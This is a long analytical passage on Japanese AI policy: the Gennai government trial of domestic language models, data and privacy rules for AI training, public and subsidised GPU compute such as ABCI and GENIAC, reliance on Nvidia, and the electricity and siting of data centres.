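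The Digital Agency planned to use and evaluate the models from about August 2026 to March 2027. It scheduled several rounds of blind comparison between September and November for tsuzumi 2, Takane and PLaMo, which run on a Japanese company's cloud, according to its *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*. Officials see answers without knowing which model wrote them and choose the one they prefer. The competing models include Claude and Nova, according to eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026).

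Hiding the names is a sensible precaution, especially as NTT Data also has the contract to develop Gennai's software. But people often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a correct one. An official who doesn't know the rules on administrative appeals cannot tell which of two explanations has left out a deadline. The agency should therefore report accuracy separately from preference, along with the time and cost of each answer.

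The agency promised to publish a summary of the results in winter 2026. Its first survey of Gennai users, reported in October, does not provide those results because it covered the platform as a whole. Of the 6,439 officials who replied, 71.7% were satisfied and 31.2% rarely or never used it, according to AiSeek's *源内の回答者71.7％が満足、週平均約1.83時間の短縮効果を推計* (2026). Some complained that Gennai's answers were not accurate enough.

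Paid procurement is due to start in fiscal 2027. As of September, the Digital Agency planned to invite bids in November, several months before the trial ends, and to run another test before choosing. It says it selects models on performance, wherever they come from, but this invitation is for domestic models. A Japanese company could therefore win a contract by beating only its Japanese rivals, even if officials preferred Claude.

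That can be justified if the government is buying a backup. It plans to develop a system from fiscal 2027 that assigns each task to a suitable domestic or foreign model and can switch to another if a supplier fails or withdraws. A second-best model is worth having in such a system, as long as it does the essential work adequately and the government is open about why it is paying for the model.

Gennai provides little financial support to the industry. The Digital Agency's supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 gave the whole programme 4.4 billion yen, just over 1% of the physical AI project's budget. Developers may benefit more from officials' corrections than from the fees.

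### Factory data and public records

Training a robot requires examples of how machines move, what their sensors record and how skilled workers handle a difficult part. Japanese companies each keep these records in their own format, and many hesitate to share them because of privacy law and trade secrets. To address this, the Liberal Democratic Party wants the economy ministry to set common formats and contract rules, and to build "data factories" where test robots generate training data on a large scale.

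Common formats would help every developer, but they don't give a manufacturer a reason to share its data. If a parts maker shares recordings of its best welder, a competitor's robot may learn the same skill. Data factories avoid this conflict because the robots there create new data that belong to no competitor. For existing recordings, the contracts would have to pay contributors or restrict who may use the resulting model.

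The party proposes larger and longer subsidies for the most promising Japanese middleware products that organise a company's data for AI, followed by government purchases. Middleware is a better target for a domestic supplier than the largest models because it takes far less compute to develop. It is also often harder to replace than the model, since it holds the customer's data and procedures together.

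Public records are easier to share, at least in principle. The party asked the Digital Agency to write early guidelines for priority fields under a bill that was before the Diet in May 2026, so that companies could use government data to develop AI. It did not repeat its 2023 proposal to supply the data for foreign models too. Tamba had gone further in 2024, suggesting limits on who may use state-held data to make domestic models more competitive. Such limits would help Japanese developers but hurt Japanese users, most of whom would keep using foreign models, which would be trained on less data about Japan.

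The government's Digital Agency is gathering an estimated 18 million pages for Gennai, or about 15.5 billion characters, including almost 80 years of the official gazette. Contractors have to clear rights, scan pages into text, clean the text and label it. The agency will not include the collection in its open release of Gennai's software, partly because of copyright and licensing.

Even this would be only a tiny fraction of a large model's training data, about 0.13% of what NII used for LLM-jp-4 if each character were one token. It is mainly useful as a reference library, where a model, Japanese or foreign, can look up the relevant document before it answers.

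### Privacy

Personal records are the hardest data to make available for AI training. In May 2026 the Liberal Democratic Party asked the government to make the fullest use of a revision of the personal information law to help companies use private data for AI. The revision was then also before the Diet. During the review that preceded the bill, the Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's privacy regulator, had proposed dropping the consent requirement when companies share personal data solely to produce statistics, a category in which it included some AI development.

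Critics can object that a patient who tells a doctor about a miscarriage or a drinking problem has agreed to be treated, not to help a company build a product. Removing the patient's name may not be enough, because a rare illness and a small town can together identify someone. Language models sometimes memorise and repeat passages from their training data, and a developer cannot easily remove one person's record from a finished model.

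Supporters reply that training is meant to extract general patterns, not facts about individuals. Asking a million patients for consent would be slow, and those who answered might differ from those who didn't, so a model trained on their records could work poorly for the others. Under the Commission's proposal, a company that received the data could use them only for the permitted purpose.

The reply is convincing for a table of average hospital stays, but less convincing for a model trained on doctors' notes, because the model may reproduce a sentence from them. Hospitals could reduce that risk by removing identifying details, training inside their own systems and testing whether the model repeats real records before anyone else uses it. Factories face less risk because a recording of a robot arm doesn't identify anyone, although a recording of the skilled worker beside it might.

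## Computing power in Japan: ABCI, subsidised GPUs and data centres

In its 2026 white paper, the Liberal Democratic Party treats compute and electricity as a foundation of the state. It expects AI agents, robots and self-driving cars to need large amounts of both, and argues that a country can use AI on its own terms only if it has enough.

Hideki Murai made this case more bluntly than any other LDP politician, including Hirai. In July 2023 Murai, who headed the government's AI strategy team, said that its "key priority is computing power" and spoke of "a real sense of crisis", according to The Japan Times (2023). Hirai is linked to the policy through the party headquarters he now leads, which published the 2023 and 2026 requests for more compute.

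Yuta Akimoto, an economy ministry official, argued more specifically in *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて* (2025) that data centres in Japan would protect data, reduce the digital deficit, attract foreign investment and shorten delays. A signal takes roughly a tenth of a second to travel through optical fibre from Tokyo to California and back. That delay hardly matters to someone waiting ten seconds for a summary, but it could be long enough for a robot to drop a glass.

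### Four meanings of "domestic"

"Domestic compute" can mean that the machines are in Japan, that a Japanese organisation owns and runs them, that only Japanese law governs them, or that their chips are Japanese. Few computers meet all four tests:

| Computer | In Japan | Japanese operator | Only Japanese law | Japanese processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cloud servers in Japan | Yes | No | No | No |
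| Sakura internet's GPU cloud | Yes | Yes | Largely | No |
| ABCI | Yes | Yes | Largely | No |
| Fugaku, a scientific supercomputer | Yes | Yes | Largely | Designed in Japan, made in Taiwan |

The entries for law say "largely" because US export rules can follow American technology abroad.

Japanese location, ownership and chips each protect against a different risk. A server in Japan responds quickly and keeps working if an undersea cable breaks, but if its owner is American, a US court can still give that owner orders. Japanese ownership removes most of that legal risk and means a US cloud company cannot withdraw the service. Only Japanese chips would protect the country if the supply of new foreign processors stopped, and chips are where Japan has furthest to go. Even FugakuNEXT, the planned successor to Fugaku, will combine Fujitsu's processors with Nvidia GPUs, according to the science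 ministry, MEXT (2026).

### ABCI

AIST, a public research institute, has run ABCI at Kashiwa, near Tokyo, since August 2018. Takano, Takizawa and colleagues (2024), in *ABCI 3.0*, give the size of each generation. One exaflops is 10¹⁸ calculations a second, here with 16-bit numbers:

| System | Start | Nvidia GPUs | Peak speed (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCI 1.0 | 2018 | 4,352 V100 | 0.55 |
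| Extension for ABCI 2.0 | 2021 | 960 A100 | 0.30 |
| ABCI 3.0 | 2024 | 6,128 H200 | 6.22 |

Training a language model takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so NII's LLM-jp-4 8B, trained on 11.7 trillion tokens, needed about 5.6 × 10²³ calculations. ABCI 3.0 could do that in 25 hours at its theoretical peak speed, or in under three days at a more realistic 40% of peak. A frontier developer's training run can be a thousand times larger, and would occupy all of ABCI 3.0 for about seven years at the same 40%.

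ABCI has already helped to produce Japanese models trained from scratch, such as Preferred Networks' PLaMo. It has also helped to produce Swallow, which AIST and the Institute of Science Tokyo made by further training Meta's Llama.

Companies and universities share ABCI. According to economy ministry official Suginoo, about 3,000 users once split 0.8 exaflops, while developers of the world's leading models apparently used at least ten times as much. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a paper on a private Japanese AI computer, reports that this sharing makes it hard for companies to get steady, predictable access at the scale they need.

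Access to ABCI is still rationed despite the upgrade. In 2026 AIST opened the year's service on 30 April to continuing users only, and limited the points they could use to buy computing time, according to ABCI's April notice (2026). New groups could apply from 30 June. On 30 October AIST announced that it would stop issuing points for the fiscal year, which runs to March 2027, according to ABCI's news page. This was most likely because users had already claimed the available time.

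As commercial clouds grow, Takano and colleagues want ABCI to concentrate on start-ups and ambitious research of national importance, with looser limits on how many machines one project may use. This division makes sense because a company that needs 50 GPUs every day can rent them elsewhere, but a university often can't rent enough for one very large experiment.

A second public machine, RIKYU, was due to begin trial use in early fiscal 2026 at the research institute RIKEN. It has 1,600 Nvidia GPUs and is for scientific AI, according to Yamamoto (2026), in *スーパーコンピュータ 「理究（RIKYU）」／「ROQUO」について*. RIKEN measured its advertised speed of 15.5 exaflops with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than longer ones, so the figure is not directly comparable with ABCI's, which is less than half as high. RIKYU has only about an eighth of Fugaku's speed with the 64-bit numbers that many scientific simulations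 need.

### How the subsidies work

The government expanded ABCI, as the Liberal Democratic Party had asked in April 2023, but it also paid private companies to build GPU clouds and rent them out.

The economy ministry adopted this second method before the party launched its AI project team. In *海外に後れを取る国内AI開発の行方* (2024), Miho Tanabe of the Daiwa Institute of Research dates the ministry's policy on securing cloud services to 19 January 2023, about two weeks before the team's launch. The white paper may have helped direct more of the money to AI.

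A company gets the subsidy in four steps:

1. Under the Economic Security Promotion Act, the government names critical products whose supply it wants to secure. It has included "cloud programs", the software behind computing services that customers use over the internet.
2. The company submits a plan. In the round that opened in February 2024, it had to offer at least 0.75 exaflops by September 2025 or 7.5 exaflops by March 2028, and keep that capacity for the length of the plan, according to the economy ministry's notes for applicants.
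3. An outside committee reviews the plan, and the ministry decides whether to approve it and how much to pay, as the ministry explained in December 2023.
4. NEDO, a state agency that funds technology, pays the grant. It can cover machines, installation, maintenance and labour, according to the ministry's answers to applicants.

According to Matsuo, the government paid between a third and a half of the main operators' costs, and spent more than 40 billion yen on compute in fiscal 2023.

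Sakura internet was an early winner, with a grant of up to 6.8 billion yen in June 2023, according to Global Trade Alert's *Japan* (2023). In April 2024 the ministry approved up to 72.5 billion yen for five projects, which it lists in METI's *Approval of Plans for Ensuring a Stable Supply of Cloud Programs* (2024):

- Sakura internet: 50.1 billion yen
- KDDI: 10.24 billion
- Highreso and its Kagawa subsidiary: 7.7 billion
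- Rutilea and AI Fukushima: 2.56 billion
- GMO Internet Group: 1.93 billion

Sakura internet could therefore receive 69% of the total. That may have been the quickest way to get a large cluster, but it made the programme depend heavily on one company.

SoftBank also takes part in the cloud programme, and by July 2025 it had installed more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. It has a separate grant of up to 30 billion yen for a data centre at Tomakomai, in Hokkaido. The grant covers up to half the project's cost, which exceeds 65 billion yen, according to economy ministry slides.

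According to Akimoto, companies with approved plans had installed about 9.8 exaflops by March 2025, and the ministry expects 60 by March 2028. These figures measure what the companies have bought or plan to buy, not how much of the time customers use the machines or whether a small developer can afford them.

### GENIAC

GENIAC helps developers pay for compute. Its three rounds between February 2024 and February 2026 supported 53 projects. In the first round, large companies received half their costs and smaller companies received a fixed grant. In later rounds, smaller companies received two-thirds of their costs, and the funding also covered data preparation.

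In the first round, developers could spend the compute money only on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, so a programme meant to strengthen Japanese AI at first sent that money to two US companies. This was defensible in early 2024, when Japanese GPU clouds were still small and a delay would have set developers back by months. From the second round, developers could choose any provider.

Akimoto reports that one project trained a model with 100 billion parameters from scratch and beat GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in Japanese. The skills gained may outlast that lead. According to the economy ministry's 2025 review, more than 300 people gained experience of model development in the first round, which favoured projects that would publish their methods. Later rounds moved towards specific uses, such as self-driving, drug discovery and live interpreting.

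### How small the sums are

Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Fortune reported in October. At a round 150 yen to the dollar, Japan's support looks like this beside it:

| Japanese support | Yen | Dollars | Time Amazon needs to spend as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU cloud grants approved in April 2024 | 72.5 billion | 0.48 billion | 19 hours |
| Physical AI model project, fiscal 2026 | 387.3 billion | 2.6 billion | 4 days |
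| All AI and chip support, yearly average to fiscal 2030 | 1.4 trillion | 9.5 billion | 16 days |

The last row spreads the government's framework of at least 10 trillion yen evenly over seven years. This comparison is the most favourable to Japan because the framework includes chip factories, loans and guarantees. Amazon's total also covers more than AI, including warehouses and services for customers around the world. The GPU grants cover only a third to a half of costs, so they imply total investment of $1 billion to $1.5 billion. None of these adjustments comes close to closing the gap between Japan's spending and Amazon's.

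The comparison shows that Japan cannot expect to train the largest models by outspending US companies, but it is a poor guide to whether Japan can run smaller ones. Gennai's trial is open to about 180,000 government employees, according to the Digital Agency. Running a model takes about two calculations per parameter per token. If each employee made ten requests a day to a model with 32 billion parameters, and each request involved 2,000 tokens, the day's work would come to 2.3 × 10²⁰ calculations. About 80 of ABCI's more than 6,000 H200s could do that in eight hours, even at a tenth of their peak speed.

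AI agents could change that result, because an agent that reads files, tries something and checks its work may use a hundred times as many tokens as a single answer. The same officials would then need about 8,000 GPUs, more than ABCI has. The party is therefore right to plan for agents, though the demand depends on how many tasks officials hand over to them.

Officials are more hopeful about the gap. Much like the party in its case for vertical AI, the Cabinet Office and METI argue in *第1回AI・半導体WG 事務局説明資料* (2026) that competition is moving from the scale of training on web data to skill in using industries' own data. But US and Chinese companies can also buy factories' data or form partnerships, and a large computer helps in using that data too.

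### Nvidia's chips and American clouds

The most obvious objection to "domestic" compute is that Japan has bought most of it from Nvidia. Its defenders can reply that owning the machines gives Japan more time to adapt if the United States cuts off access. A GPU already in Kashiwa keeps working if exports stop, whereas a US company can close a foreign customer's account in minutes.

GPUs age quickly, which limits how much Japan's existing ones would help if the supply of new chips were cut off. According to ABCI's figures, each H200 has about three times the peak speed of the A100s that AIST installed in 2021, and eight times that of the V100s from 2018. After a cut-off, ministries could run their existing models for years, but Japanese developers would fall further behind with each new generation of chips.

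Because GPUs age, a single grant is also a poor basis for an industry. A cloud company that bought GPUs in 2024 will soon have to replace them, and if customers haven't paid enough to cover the cost, it will ask the state for more money. Tanabe warns in *世界が再注目、実現に動き出すソブリンAI* (2025) that AI revenues are hard to predict and that private companies can't easily keep up such investment alone. Old GPUs can still earn money by running smaller models. Long contracts with ministries and hospitals would make that income more dependable than further grants would, and would show whether anyone wants the service.

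The Liberal Democratic Party wants to spread server supply across friendly countries, build up server manufacturing in Japan and support the design of chips for robots and cars. These steps could make Japan less vulnerable in some areas, but the party sets no date for a Japanese replacement for Nvidia's training chips.

A similar objection applies to Government Cloud, the commercial services that the Digital Agency approves for national and local government systems. The agency chose Sakura internet conditionally in November 2023, and the company had until March 2026 to meet all 305 technical requirements, according to Sakura internet (2026). On 27 March the agency confirmed it as the first Japanese provider, alongside four US companies, according to Jiji Press's *Sakura Internet Formally Selected as "Govt Cloud" Provider*.

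Tanabe says providers must store data in Japan and must not disclose it to foreign governments. An American provider ordered by a US court to hand over data would have to break either the order or the Japanese rule. Ministries can avoid most of that conflict by using Sakura internet, but approving the company won't by itself move their systems. A pension database that relies on Amazon's own software may need months of rewriting before it can run elsewhere, and with only one Japanese provider, ministries would have little bargaining power over price.

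### Electricity and where to put data centres

ABCI's building can supply 6 megawatts, or about one kilowatt per GPU, including its share of the power for other equipment. At that rate, SoftBank's Tomakomai centre could run about 10,000 similar GPUs on the 10 megawatts planned for fiscal 2026, and about 300,000 if it grows to the 300 megawatts SoftBank hopes for.

Getting power to a data centre can take longer than buying its chips. Some customers wait more than ten years for a grid connection, according to Akimoto, because power companies extend the network as each application arrives, and applicants who aren't ready hold up the others. A data centre could miss two or three generations of GPUs in that time. The government wants to build power lines in advance in selected regions and plan them together with telecoms, a policy it calls "watt-bit" cooperation. But the Ministry of Internal Affairs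 and Communications' schedule runs into the late 2030s, too late to help with the shortage the party expects from AI agents.

The Liberal Democratic Party asks the economy ministry to keep revising its forecasts of electricity demand and to combine nuclear, thermal and renewable power without relying too much on any of them. The party doesn't estimate how much extra power AI will need, and it avoids choosing which source should supply it first, although restarting a nuclear reactor and building a gas plant raise very different objections. It also wants more efficient machines, including ones that carry data between chips by light instead of electrical wiring.

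Matsuo suggests training models when renewable power is plentiful. Developers regularly save a model's state, so they can pause training and resume it without losing much work. But GPUs are expensive, and leaving them idle for a quarter of the time raises their cost per hour of use by a third, which could easily exceed the saving on electricity.

The party also wants to spread data centres around the country, starting with small modular ones. Most are now around Tokyo and Osaka, where building new grid connections takes longer, according to METI's interim report of October 2024. SoftBank adds in an interview about Tomakomai (SoftBank, 2026) that a major disaster in either region could disrupt services.

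Small regional sites work well for running models because each can serve its own users. They work much less well for training a large model, which requires thousands of GPUs to exchange results constantly and is best done with them side by side. Japan would also need a few large sites like Tomakomai, and the party says little about how to divide the limited power between the two kinds of site.

The party's most useful answer is to give priority to domestic sites for public administration, critical infrastructure, sensitive data and real-time control, while accepting foreign data centres for some other work. For example, a system that controls trains in Osaka clearly belongs in Japan, but a company could translate its public brochures on a server in Singapore.

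It is harder to say where models should be trained, because the answer depends on the data. A developer working with patients' notes has good reason to keep them in Japan, but one using only published text could train wherever electricity is cheap and bring the finished model home. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick.
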